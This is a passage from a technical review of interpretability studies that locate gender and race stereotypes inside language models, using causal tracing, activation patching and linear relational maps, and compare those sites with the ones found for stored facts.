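MLP layers had their largest effect near the bottom of the network, at the last token of the occupation, while attention had its largest effect near the top, at the final word. Cai and colleagues also repeated the test that holds MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring the rest. The low layers lost their effect and the high layers kept most of theirs, just as with facts. This suggests that the embedding of "nurse" is not enough on its own, and that the low MLP layers help make its representation gendered. GPT-2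 XL also relied on some high MLP layers, such as layer 35 of 48, more than GPT-J did.

Two choices in the experiment make the results harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues corrupted every word in the sentence, including "is crying because", which makes a pronoun likely to come next. They then measured bias as the absolute value of P(he) − P(she), which shrinks whenever both pronouns become less likely by the same factor. In an invented example, the clean run gives "she" 40% and "he" 10%, and the corrupted run gives them 4% and 1%. The gap falls from 30 points to 3, but "she" is still four times as likely as "he". A site that restores the gap may therefore only make a pronoun likely again, without changing how strongly the model favors one gender. This is a bigger problem for the final word than for "nurse", which does little to signal that a pronoun comes next, so the early MLP result is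 safer than the result at the final word.

### From groups to traits

*BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests stereotypes in the other direction, from group to trait. Each sentence names a group, and the model has to assess a trait. For example, one pair is "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". The sentences come from StereoSet, a standard benchmark for stereotypes. Xu and colleagues added noise to the words for the group, restored single activations, and measured the gap between the two sentences' log-probabilities. They averaged the results over 500 sentences in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019.

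For gender, MLP layers 0 to 5 mattered far more than attention, with a peak at layer 5. For race, the range extended to layer 10. Higher layers mattered at the token just before the trait, where the model predicts it.

The early peak for gender is hard to attribute to a stereotype. Words such as "girls" and "mother" have a factual gender, and a model has to represent "girls" as female before it can apply a stereotype about them. The low layers may do only that, while the link to "soft" arises elsewhere. The measure also counts any absolute difference between the sentences' probabilities as bias, but even a model without gender bias would give them different probabilities because "soft" and "determined" are not equally common.

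### Are the sites really lower than those for facts?

The table gives each site's relative depth, which is its layer number divided by the number of layers in the model.

| Study and model | Association | MLP layers at the subject, job, group or illness | Relative depth | Important sites later in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Entity facts | Ten layers centred on 17 | About 25–45% | Attention in upper layers |
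| Limisiewicz and colleagues, LLaMA 7B | Job and pronoun | 0–5 | 0–16% | MLP layers 18–25 (56–78%) |
| Cai and colleagues, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Job and pronoun | Bottom layers | Low | Attention in top layers |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium | Gender and trait | 0–5 | 0–21% | Upper layers before the trait |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium | Race and trait | 0–10 | 0–42% | Upper layers before the trait |
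| Ahsan and colleagues, OLMo-7B-Instruct | Illness and gender | 18 | 56% | Not scanned for other components |
| Ahsan and colleagues, OLMo-7B-Instruct | Illness and race | 4 and 18–20 | 13% and 56–63% | Not scanned for other components |

Ahsan and colleagues inserted activations from a different prompt instead of restoring clean ones, so their layers are not directly comparable with the others.

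Most of the stereotype sites lie lower than the reference band for facts, but that band comes from a single model, and other work on facts finds lower layers too. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that early MLP layers add most of a subject's attributes. Hochman and colleagues found that by layer 4.6 of 32, Llama 3.1 8B had usually processed the subject enough to give the right answer. Going by that figure, layers 0–5 in LLaMA 7B are where one would expect to find a fact. Cai and colleagues also present their finding of low MLP layers as consistent with the research on facts.

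The words may also explain part of the difference. "Nurse" and "girls" are short, common words that a model can recognize almost at once, whereas it has to combine several tokens to recognize "Space Needle". If low layers are enough for "nurse" because it is an easy word, they should also be enough for facts about "France". None of the three tracing studies tested entity facts with the same procedure, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

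The experiments also differ in how much they restored. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect on a fact, while Limisiewicz and colleagues restored one layer at a time and still found clear patterns. Limisiewicz and colleagues' regression may detect shifts that are consistent across many professions but too small to matter for a single answer. A job's gender could instead be more localized than a fact, but this is less likely.

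The late MLP layers are a better candidate for a real difference between stereotypes and facts. For facts in GPT-2 XL, attention mattered more than MLP layers at the end of the prompt. For gender, Cai and colleagues found that high MLP layers contributed in the same model, and Limisiewicz and colleagues found a clear MLP region at the last token in LLaMA. Choosing between "he" and "she" may require more computation at the end of the prompt than copying "Seattle", or part of the stereotype may arise there. Restoring clean activations can't distinguish these explanations, because a late activation already contains the effects of everything before it.

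### Newer models

The models in these tracing studies date from 2023 or earlier. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) examined three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. Its questions offer a stereotyped answer. For example, one describes a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab by phone and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone.

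They used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching. It doesn't need a separate run for each site, because it estimates the effect of restoring a layer from the slope of the output:

effect of layer l ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corrupted).

Here, a is the residual stream after layer l, and m is the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the strongest competitor. The gradient ∇m, computed on the corrupted run, measures how fast m changes as a changes.

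In all three models, the estimated effect was largest at the final layer, but this isn't evidence that stereotypes arise there. The vector at the last position after the final layer completely determines the output, so restoring it has the full effect for any behaviour, including recalling a fact. The layer where an effect first became detectable is more informative. This was layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen and Gemma, between about a third and a half of the way up, though the association could arise earlier.

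Tumurchuluun and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish sequences that end in the stereotyped answer from sequences that end in the correct one. The probes worked best in the middle of the network, at layer 15 in Llama and layers 21 to 23 in the other two. But the text in these questions contains evidence against the stereotype, so the stereotyped answer is also wrong. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that an answer contradicts the text, without detecting a stereotype.

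Two other recent results point towards lower layers, though neither traces a stereotype as the earlier studies did. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines gender-associated phrasing by patching each of a model's 28 layers in turn, using 1,034 pairs of prompts. Patching layers 0 to 7 changed the output most, with an average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) of 6.4 to 6.6. At layer 22 the average was still 5.4, a decline of less than a fifth, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the effects as localizable in the early layers.

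*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) ranks the components of a 12-layer GPT-2 by a contrastive score and counts how many of the top 200 MLP features fall in each layer. Layer 4 had 33, about twice as many as an even spread would give, but every layer had at least eight. Among the top 200 attention features, layer 0 had the most, with 30. These counts show where components respond differently to stereotyped text but don't measure how those components affect the output.

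### Switching a patient's gender

Ahsan and colleagues are the main source for the claim that gender is encoded in the middle MLP layers. While the model processes a request for a patient description, they replace one MLP output with the output for "Male" in "The patient is Male", without corrupting the input.

To find the most effective site, they used six illnesses for which the model produced too many women, including multiple sclerosis, asthma and rheumatoid arthritis. They told the model to start its answer with "Gender:", so that the gender would come at a fixed point, and scored each site by

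rewrite score = (p*(Male) − p(Male)) / (1 − p(Male)),

where p and p* are the probabilities of "Male" before and after the replacement. A score of 1 means that the patch made "Male" certain. On average, layer 18 at the last token of the illness scored highest. For rheumatoid arthritis and sarcoidosis, an earlier part of the name worked better, much as "Mitsubishi" worked better than "Electric" for facts.

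In this scan, Ahsan and colleagues patched only MLP outputs, citing research on facts to justify the choice. Their experiment could therefore show which MLP layer has the greatest influence on gender, but not whether attention has more. It doesn't independently support the idea that stereotypes and facts share MLP layers, because they assumed that MLP layers were the place to look.

The patch worked only when Ahsan and colleagues at least doubled its strength. The unscaled "Male" activation did not switch the gender of patients with sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis. After scaling, the rest of the description remained fluent, and the text was about as predictable to a separate model as before.

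Ahsan and colleagues then looked for the same signal in an illness that only men get. They took the activation for "prostate" from a request about prostate cancer and inserted it into requests about other illnesses. This also worked, again with scaling. Next they tried the method on occupations. OLMo completed 17 sentence frames for each of 28 jobs stereotyped as female, and they kept the 46 sentences in which it used a female pronoun. They used 20 of these to choose a scaling factor of five and tested the other 26. The patch changed the pronoun to a male one in 25 of them, and raising the factor to seven changed the last one. For instance, OLMo now continued "The nurse was fired because" with "he".

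So the model has some gender signal that works for both patients and nurses, and later layers respond to it wherever it comes from, even a word about a gland. This is evidence of a shared representation of gender, and it supports the idea that late layers turn a general gender signal into words. It doesn't show where the association between nurses and women is stored, because the patch itself supplied the gender signal.

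### The weaker case for a spread-out race signal

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that race is more dispersed than gender. Without intervention, 69% of the sarcoidosis patients OLMo generated were Black and 74% of the hepatitis B patients were Asian, compared with about 38% and 21% in the US studies they cite. They tried to replace these races with others by patching at layer 4, at layer 19, or at several neighbouring layers together. Averaged over target races, patching worked best with wide windows, extending up to five layers on either side.

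The individual results in the paper's appendix are less clear. The table below averages them over the three races that Ahsan and colleagues tried to produce for each illness.

| Patch | Hepatitis B patients of the target race | Sarcoidosis patients of the target race |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 alone, normal strength | 61% | 76% |
| Layer 4 alone, doubled | 78% | 76% |
| Layer 4 with up to five layers on either side | 77% | 74% |
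| Layer 19 alone, normal strength | 12% | 43% |
| Layer 19 alone, five times as strong | 38% | 56% |
| Layer 19 with five layers on either side | 55% | 80% |

At layer 4, patching a wide window of layers was not clearly better than patching a single layer. A wider window helped at layer 19, but mostly for one group. When Ahsan and colleagues tried to make the model's hepatitis B patients Hispanic, patching layer 19 alone succeeded 1% of the time, and adding one layer on each side raised this to 98%. For Black and white patients with the same illness, strengthening layer 19 alone worked better than the widest window.

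How race compares with gender depends on the strength of the patch. When the patch was scaled, only gender switched every time. At normal strength, patching layer 18 failed to switch gender. Patching layer 4 alone changed the race of hepatitis B patients in 98% of cases when the target was Hispanic, 72% when it was Black, and only 13% when it was white. By that measure, race is easier to change from a single layer.

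Patching more layers also didn't always help. For Black patients with hepatitis B, widening the patch at layer 4 by one layer on each side cut the success rate from 72% to 8%. If each layer held a small share of the information, adding layers should have strengthened the effect. The patched layers evidently interact in some other way, perhaps because the inserted activations disrupt the model's processing of the illness.

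There is some independent support for a wider spread. In GPT-2 medium, the layers that mattered for race extended higher than those for gender, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), which examines race and ethnicity cues in several models, also describes demographic information as distributed. But "distributed" can mean several things, and the patching results show only an effect for race at more than one depth.

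### Overriding gender is not the same as finding the stereotype

A patch at layer 18 could control a patient's gender even if that layer does not store the link between multiple sclerosis and women. As with edits to facts, a large enough addition to the residual stream at one point can outweigh contributions from elsewhere in the network.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the model makes the patient male if the total gender signal is positive and female if it is negative. The inserted "Male" activation contributes +3, replacing whatever the MLP at layer 18 would have contributed.

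| | Most of the signal comes from elsewhere | Most of the signal comes from layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from other components | −4 | −1 |
| Signal from the MLP layer at 18 | −1 | −4 |
| Total without a patch | −5 (female) | −5 (female) |
| Total with a normal patch | −4 + 3 = −1 (female) | −1 + 3 = +2 (male) |
| Total with a doubled patch | −4 + 6 = +2 (male) | −1 + 6 = +5 (male) |

The two models behave identically without a patch, and a doubled patch makes both produce men. They differ only under the normal patch. Ahsan and colleagues observed that the normal patch failed, which matches the model that gets most of its signal from outside the patched site.

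The failed patch replaced the layer's own output for multiple sclerosis with a male signal, yet the patients remained women. Even without that layer's output, the other components must therefore have favoured women by more than the inserted signal could offset. These components might include the embedding of the illness, earlier MLP layers, attention at other positions, or later layers that hold a second copy of the association.

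This result rules out layer 18 as the only source of the bias, but it doesn't prove that layer 18 contributes little. In the same simplified model, a weak patch worth +0.6 would fail against a remaining signal of −1 and succeed when doubled, however much layer 18 had contributed before the patch removed it. A weak patch is plausible because the embedding of "male" already encodes gender, so the MLP at layer 18 may have little to add.

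Another experiment in the same paper shows that gender is easy to override in more than one place. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, removed the words that revealed their gender, and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. This time they inserted a residual-stream vector for "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt, again at layer 18 and at double strength. When the prompt asked for the patient's gender, the model gave the inserted one in about 95% of cases. It also judged patients to be at risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the "Female" vector than with the "Male" one. Later computation can pick up a gender signal from the last token, but that doesn't mean the model stores the patient's gender there.

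Two simple tests would come closer to locating the association between multiple sclerosis and women. The first would remove the output of layer 18 at the name of the illness, without inserting anything, and check whether the share of women falls. The second would insert the activation for "multiple sclerosis", at normal strength, into a request about an illness for which the model produces equal numbers of men and women. If most of the generated patients are then women, the activation carries the association, although earlier layers may have produced it. Cai and colleagues and Limisiewicz and colleagues restored clean activations, which resembles the second test because it uses the original activation at its original strength. The early MLP sites they found are therefore better evidence about occupations than layer 18 is about illnesses.

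Ahsan and colleagues came close to the second test once. They inserted the MLP activation for "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, into requests about colon cancer, where OLMo made only 8% of patients women. The share rose to 96% without any scaling of the activation, so the MLP activation for an illness can carry enough gender information to determine the patient's gender. But preeclampsia affects only people who are or have recently been pregnant, so its association with women is more like that of "sister" than that of "nurse". Ahsan and colleagues report no such test for multiple sclerosis, which affects both men and women.

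## Do remembered facts and group-based guesses look alike when compared directly?

The studies that traced stereotypes did not test entity facts with the same procedure. Saynova and colleagues come closer by using the same questions, such as where someone was born, to compare answers the model has probably memorized with answers it can only guess, for instance from how a name sounds. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

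Guessing someone's nationality from their name counts as a stereotypical association because it links a group, such as people with Korean-sounding names, to a trait.

### Sorting memories from guesses

Saynova and colleagues' method, PRISM, sorts a model's answers by three criteria. The answer must be of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a place name and not "the". It must be stable, meaning it is among the model's three most likely next words for at least five rewordings of the question. And there must be no sign that the model used a shortcut.

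They used simpler prompts to look for shortcuts. To test for a guess from the name, they gave the model the name followed by "is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether its original answer was among the ten most likely completions. To test for a guess from the wording, they replaced the name with "He" or "She". For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", which counts as a guess from the wording under this test. A third test catches answers that repeat part of the name, such as "Hell" as the origin of "Olre Hellspirit".

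For exact recall, they kept stable, correct answers about real subjects whose Wikipedia pages had enough readers in 2019, and excluded any answer that a filter had flagged as relying on a shortcut. This left 1,322 prompts about only 191 facts for GPT-2 XL.

For heuristic guesses, Saynova and colleagues used invented subjects. An online generator supplied 1,000 personal names in the style of the game Dungeons & Dragons, 200 each that sounded German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese, and names for towns, bands and companies. The researchers removed any that exactly matched an entry in Wikidata, a large public database. They then kept the stable answers that showed exactly one type of shortcut. For instance, GPT-2 XL completed "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" with "Japan". For comparison, they also included unstable answers, which appeared for only one wording, and continuations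 of ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that the filters let some guesses through. One of the paper's own examples of exact recall is "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Singapore". Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so this could be a guess based on the name.

Some answers also fit neither category. GPT-2 XL gave "philosophy" as the field of the invented "Nina Schopenhauer", presumably by applying a stored fact about the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer to her. Saynova and colleagues excluded such cases unless a filter flagged a shortcut.

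### What tracing found for each kind of answer

They traced 1,000 prompts of each kind with Meng and colleagues' procedure, but divided each indirect effect by the total effect:

normalized effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / |P_clean − P_corrupted|.

This gives a prompt whose answer has a probability of 5% the same weight as one whose answer has a probability of 80%. They also repeated Geva, Bastings and colleagues' attention knockout, applying it to nine layers at a time. The figures below are for GPT-2 XL.

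| Kind of answer | Most important sites in tracing | Largest fall in probability, attention to the subject blocked | Largest fall, attention to other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristic guess | No decisive site | Almost none | 20% |
| Unstable answer | Late layers at the last token | 40% | 50% |
| Ordinary text | Late layers at the last token | 7% | 50% |

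Only exact recall produced the well-known peak in the middle MLP layers. For heuristic guesses, the last token of the subject mattered somewhat more than it did for ordinary text, but no position stood out. When Saynova and colleagues converted intermediate outputs into words, the MLP layers at the end of the prompt often already had the guessed answer as their top word. They conclude that the late MLP layers at that position produce the guess. Tracing in the two Llama models led to the same conclusions.

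The difference also shows up in individual prompts. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the kind of answer from a prompt's tracing results alone. It was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 78% for Llama 2 7B, against 25% by chance. It mistook exact recall for a heuristic guess in 52 of 250 cases for GPT-2 XL, but in only 17 of 250 for Llama 2 7B. So the two kinds of answer usually look different, though they overlap considerably in GPT-2 XL.

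### How a minority of facts can produce the classic peak

Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 exact recalls, 340 heuristic guesses and 330 unstable answers. The average again peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts were not exact recall.

Averaging in percentage points, as Meng and colleagues did, makes this more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring a site recovers half of the total effect for both a fact and a guess. A fact whose probability had fallen from 80% to 10% regains 35 points, while a guess whose probability had fallen from 8% to 2% regains only 3, so the average mostly reflects the fact. Normalizing weakened the peak in the mixture but did not remove it, so unequal probabilities are only part of the explanation.

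The original facts were probably a mixture as well. The filters flagged a possible shortcut in 510 of the 1,209 prompts in Meng and colleagues' dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Because the dataset has a single wording per fact, Saynova and colleagues could check only some of their conditions for exact recall, and only about 478 prompts met those. They don't claim that the original peak came from a mixture. The peak is clearest in their exact-recall cases, so their results support Meng and colleagues' account for facts that the model remembers.

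Tracing maps for stereotypes could have the same problem. Cai and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sentences about jobs, and a few jobs with a large gap between "he" and "she" could dominate the average. A site that stands out in the average may matter for those jobs but little for the others.

Some of the difference between remembered and guessed answers may come from how probable the answers are, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. Their main maps use the prompts in each group whose answers had the highest probabilities. When they used the prompts with the lowest-probability answers instead, the last token became more important.

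### Guesses from a name and guesses from the wording

The heuristic guesses include two very different processes. Answering "Japan" for Hirashima Hideyoshi depends on the group the name suggests, while answering "Canada" for Balo Windhair depends on the phrase "has a citizenship of". Only the first resembles a stereotype, so the map that combines them could be misleading.

In an appendix, Saynova and colleagues separate guesses based on the prompt's wording from guesses based on a name. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, the end of the prompt mattered more, relative to the subject, for wording-based guesses than for name-based ones. The combined map therefore understates how much the name matters in a group-based guess. In the knockout experiments, blocking attention to the subject raised the probability of wording-based answers and slightly lowered the probability of name-based answers. The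 near-zero effect in the table above is partly the result of these two changes cancelling out.

The slight effect for names is still strange, because if "Japan" comes from "Hirashima Hideyoshi", attention has to carry that information to the end of the prompt. The knockout covers only nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at a time, so the information may get through in the others. It could also move first to words such as "citizenship" and reach the end from there. Or some of these answers may not depend on the name at all, because a frequently mentioned country can easily be among ten likely completions. Saynova and colleagues say the small effects need further analysis.

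The appendix weakens the claim that group-based guesses have no important site at the subject, but they still differ in degree from remembered facts. The same kind of block that cut the probability of exact recall by 80% had little effect on a guess from a name. If the guess depends on the name, information from the name reaches the end of the prompt by more routes than a remembered fact does.

### An invented name is not like "nurse"

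These results apply less clearly to stereotypes about occupations. No MLP layer can hold a record of where an invented person such as Serok Nuvrome is from, so the design of the experiment almost guarantees that there will be no strong peak at his name. But the model has seen the word "nurse" very often, and an MLP layer can easily have keys that match it. The tracing studies did find important MLP layers at the words for jobs.

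PRISM therefore provides good evidence about stereotypes in which an unfamiliar name suggests a group, but less evidence about stereotypes attached to familiar words. Exact recall involves individual facts about well-known subjects, while heuristic guesses involve group associations and unknown subjects. Either the type of association or the familiarity of the subject could have removed the peak.

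One could separate the two by comparing different associations of the same familiar word. A model may associate "nurse" with both "she" and "hospital". The association with "hospital" is commonsense knowledge. Like a stereotype, it concerns a class, but most people would want the model to keep it.

### Commonsense knowledge as an intermediate case

Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, traced and edited commonsense knowledge in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. They note that a commonsense question often has many right answers; for example, an apple can be red, green or yellow. They therefore asked the models to judge whether short statements were plausible. The correct answer is "True" for "Soil absorbs oil" and "False" for a statement about a tree kicking a ball.

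The original models did poorly on this task, and tracing them revealed no pattern. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on examples of the task. Tracing the fine-tuned models revealed clear sites at the subject, the verb and the object. Researchers usually corrupt and edit only the subject for facts about entities, but whether soil absorbs oil depends on all three words.

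The position also mattered for editing. Gupta and colleagues started from MEMIT, which extends the rank-one edit to several MLP layers and can change thousands of facts at once. Applying it at the subject, as is usual for facts, gave poor results. They also tried the verb and the object, and searched for better ranges of layers. For GPT-2 XL, this raised the F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, by 4.58 points on one validation set and 1.99 on another. On separate test sets, the edited model beat models repaired by further fine-tuning by about 11 points.

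So knowledge about a class can be localized enough to edit in MLP layers, and a stereotype need not be spread across the network just because it concerns a class. But the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, which may have revealed sites that already held the knowledge or created them while teaching the model to answer "True" or "False". A stereotype in a pretrained model has not been through that kind of training, so the result may not apply to it.

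### Reading an answer off the subject with one linear map

The best evidence that facts and stereotypes are alike concerns how a model uses what it has stored. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied 47 relations, including both facts, such as the capitals of countries, and stereotypes, such as the genders that models associate with jobs. They tested whether a single linear map could replace most of the model's computation for each relation.

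Let s be the vector at the last token of the subject after some intermediate layer, such as the vector for "Miles Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the". Let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the next word, "trumpet". Everything the model does between them is a complicated function, o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt. Near a known example s₀, calculus gives the approximation

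F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = W s + b.

The matrix W is the Jacobian ∂F/∂s, which measures how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The constant b is F(s₀, c) − W s₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation and called the result a linear relational embedding. The map responded too weakly to differences between subjects, so they multiplied W by a constant (2.25 for GPT-J).

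They tested the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which W s + b gives the same top word as the full model. For the other test, they used the map in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they calculated the change

Δs = W†(o′ − o),

where o′ is the final vector for a guitarist and W† is an approximate inverse of W. They added Δs to the subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed to "guitar".

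The averages below weight each relation equally and cover the 46 relations for which the paper lists GPT-J scores. The one missing relation is the gender that the model associates with university degrees.

| Kind of relation | Relations | Possible answers per relation | Average faithfulness | Average success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 5–968 | 48% | 72% |
| Commonsense | 8 | 3–51 | 64% | 88% |
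| Linguistic | 6 | 18–95 | 78% | 92% |
| Bias | 6 | 2–8 | 83% | 98% |

Stereotypes appear even easier to read from the subject than facts, but the bias relations are small, and most have only two possible answers.

| Bias relation | Examples | Possible answers | Layer read, out of 28 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation and gender | 19 | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Name and birthplace | 31 | 8 | 7 | 92% |
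| Name and religion | 31 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Name and gender | 19 | 2 | Embedding | 80% |
| Characteristic and gender | 30 | 2 | 1 | 77% |
| Occupation and age | 45 | 2 | 5 | 68% |

The 98% for occupation and gender comes from very few jobs. Hernandez and colleagues used eight of the 19 jobs to estimate the map, then tested it only on those of the remaining eleven for which GPT-J gave the expected gender, which was about ten. This excluded any job for which the model went against the stereotype. They repeated the procedure 24 times with different selections, but always from the same 19 jobs.

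The small number of answers explains part of the high score but probably not all of it. Among factual relations with similarly few answers, faithfulness was 76% for athletes and their sports (five answers), 59% for musicians and their instruments (six) and 56% for landmarks and their continents (five). All three scores are lower than those of the two bias relations with five and eight answers. The maps for comparatives, superlatives and past tenses scored above 90% even though each had more than 50 possible answers.

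Faithfulness varies more among facts than between facts and stereotypes. It was 92% for the largest cities of countries but only 6% for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name dozens of these executives. No linear map that Hernandez and colleagues tried did better on the executives. Whether a linear map works therefore doesn't distinguish facts from stereotypes.

These scores also don't measure how strong a stereotype is, because they count only the top word. A job for which the model gives "woman" 51% of the probability is treated the same as one for which it gives 99%. A map could therefore reproduce the top word every time and still get its probability badly wrong.

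### The maps find properties such as gender or country

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) examined what these maps compute by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If a map were specific to its own relation, it should fail on the subjects of other relations.

Many of the maps worked for related questions. The maps for the gender of occupations, characteristics and university degrees were largely interchangeable, with scores of around 65% in GPT-J. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map made for characteristics. Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract a general property, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject. They found similar groups of relations in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

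One of these groups includes both facts and stereotypes. Christ and colleagues identify "country" as the common property behind the country a city is in, which is an entity fact, and the birthplace a name suggests, which is a group-based guess like those in PRISM. If one map can serve both relations, the model can use the same code for "Japan" whether it has remembered that country or inferred it from a name.

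A score of 65% for gender is modest, however, because a map that always gave the more common of the two answers would be right at least half the time. Three maps that favoured the same gender would therefore look partly interchangeable. A map can also work for relations with different meanings. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives too, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as their adjective, and the score depends only on the first token of an answer.

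Compressing the maps also shows that they are redundant. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues trained a joint representation with fewer than a million parameters that gave more accurate answers than the full-size maps estimated from Jacobians. It could also produce maps for arithmetic relations outside its training data, with 96% accuracy. For new relations in ordinary language, it succeeded only when it had been trained on a very similar relation. This again suggests that the maps draw on a set of properties, each used in several relations.

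### How much the subject already carries

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the maps work much better for some relations than others. They put each subject in the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used Jacobians to estimate which words the subject's vector made the model likely to produce. Then they checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer to a specific question, such as the capital of a country. They made the list without using any information about the question.

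Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this ranking predicted the faithfulness of the maps fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A linear map therefore seems to work best when the subject already makes the answer prominent. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69. In GPT-J, the model behind most of Hernandez and colleagues' results, converting the subject's vector into words predicted faithfulness slightly better.

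To separate what the subject contributes from what the question contributes, Rohweder and colleagues also tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The linear map for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. When they replaced its subject term, W s, with the one from the map for largest cities and kept its constant, b, the mixed map still gave 12 correct capitals. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The constant for capitals alone gave no correct answers.

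This suggests that the subject term supplies several kinds of information about the country, while the constant largely determines which kind of answer the model gives. The experiment covers only four factual relations, but stereotypes could easily work the same way. The vector for "nurse" might contain information about gender as well as hospitals and patients, and a prompt that calls for a pronoun would lead the model to use the gender information.

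Rohweder and colleagues did not test that case. They excluded relations about occupations, university degrees and characteristics because their neutral prompt was meant for named entities. The three bias relations they kept all start from a name. In OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness was 97% for both birthplace and religion, but only 53% for gender, compared with 80% for gender in GPT-J. Gender was tested on fewer than ten names, so we can't conclude much from either gender result.

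They also warn that a map can be faithful by elimination when there are very few possible answers. It may pick one of two genders using little information about the subject, and the score would not show this. This problem also applies to the maps for occupation and gender. The high average for bias relations is therefore weak evidence that a model represents stereotypes more simply than facts.

PRISM includes a similar case. For the actor Barry Sobel, the method produced words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", apparently because of Henry Sobel, a well-known rabbi in Brazil. As with Nina Schopenhauer, the model seems to have used information about a better-known person with the same surname. Part of a name can evidently lead a model to information about another person as well as about a group, which makes it hard to separate remembered facts cleanly from guesses in answers about people.

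### Why a shared readout does not reveal where the association is stored

PRISM found a difference between remembered facts and group-based guesses, while the linear maps suggest a similarity. The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the computation. PRISM traces which of the network's components the answer depends on, and a linear map describes what the rest of the model does with a vector it has already computed.

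The vector s is a running sum, and because W is linear, it acts on each contribution to that sum separately:

W s + b = W e + Σ W a(l) + Σ W m(l) + b.

Here e is the embedding, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer l. The sums run up to the layer where s is read. Very different contributions can add up to the same total. The invented numbers in this example show how much each source contributes to the answer's lead in score over its nearest competitor.

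| Source of the signal | "Space Needle" and "Seattle" | "Nurse" and "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Attention so far | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| MLP layers so far | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In this example, a linear map reads both answers equally well. Removing the MLP contributions would reduce the score for "Seattle" from 4.0 to 1.0, but the score for "she" would fall only to 2.8. If an engineer concluded from the linear map that both answers were stored in the same place and edited the MLP layers, most of the stereotype would remain.

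The association may also lie in the layers after s. W summarizes all the later processing, including the late MLP layers at the end of the prompt. At layer 4, the vector for "nurse" might already contain a signal for "female", or it might only identify the job as care work, which later layers turn into "she". W s can favour "she" either way, so the map's faithfulness can't show which happens. A lean towards "he" that doesn't depend on the job, such as the one Limisiewicz and colleagues measured, would largely end up in b.

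The reverse test has the same limitation. In every trial, Hernandez and colleagues changed the gender that GPT-J associated with a job by altering the job's vector at layer 4 of 28. This overrides the model's own signal, as patching the gender of patients did, but doesn't show where that signal comes from.

The layers at which the maps worked best are weak evidence about storage. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by how well the reverse edits worked. The median was layer 4 for the six bias relations and layer 6 for the 26 factual ones. For names and gender, the best map worked directly on the embedding, before any attention or MLP layer had processed the name. The map from presidents to the years of their election also worked best on the embedding, so this departure from the usual account of facts is not unique to bias relations.

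## How much of a stereotype is carried by embeddings, attention heads and late layers?

A linear map can show that the vector for "nurse" leads to "she" without showing which parts of the network put the gender signal there. Researchers have examined embeddings, attention heads and late layers separately and found information about gender or other social groups in all of them. How much each contributes is less certain, because different methods give different estimates for the same model, and some of these estimates would be much the same for any behaviour.

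### Gender in the embeddings

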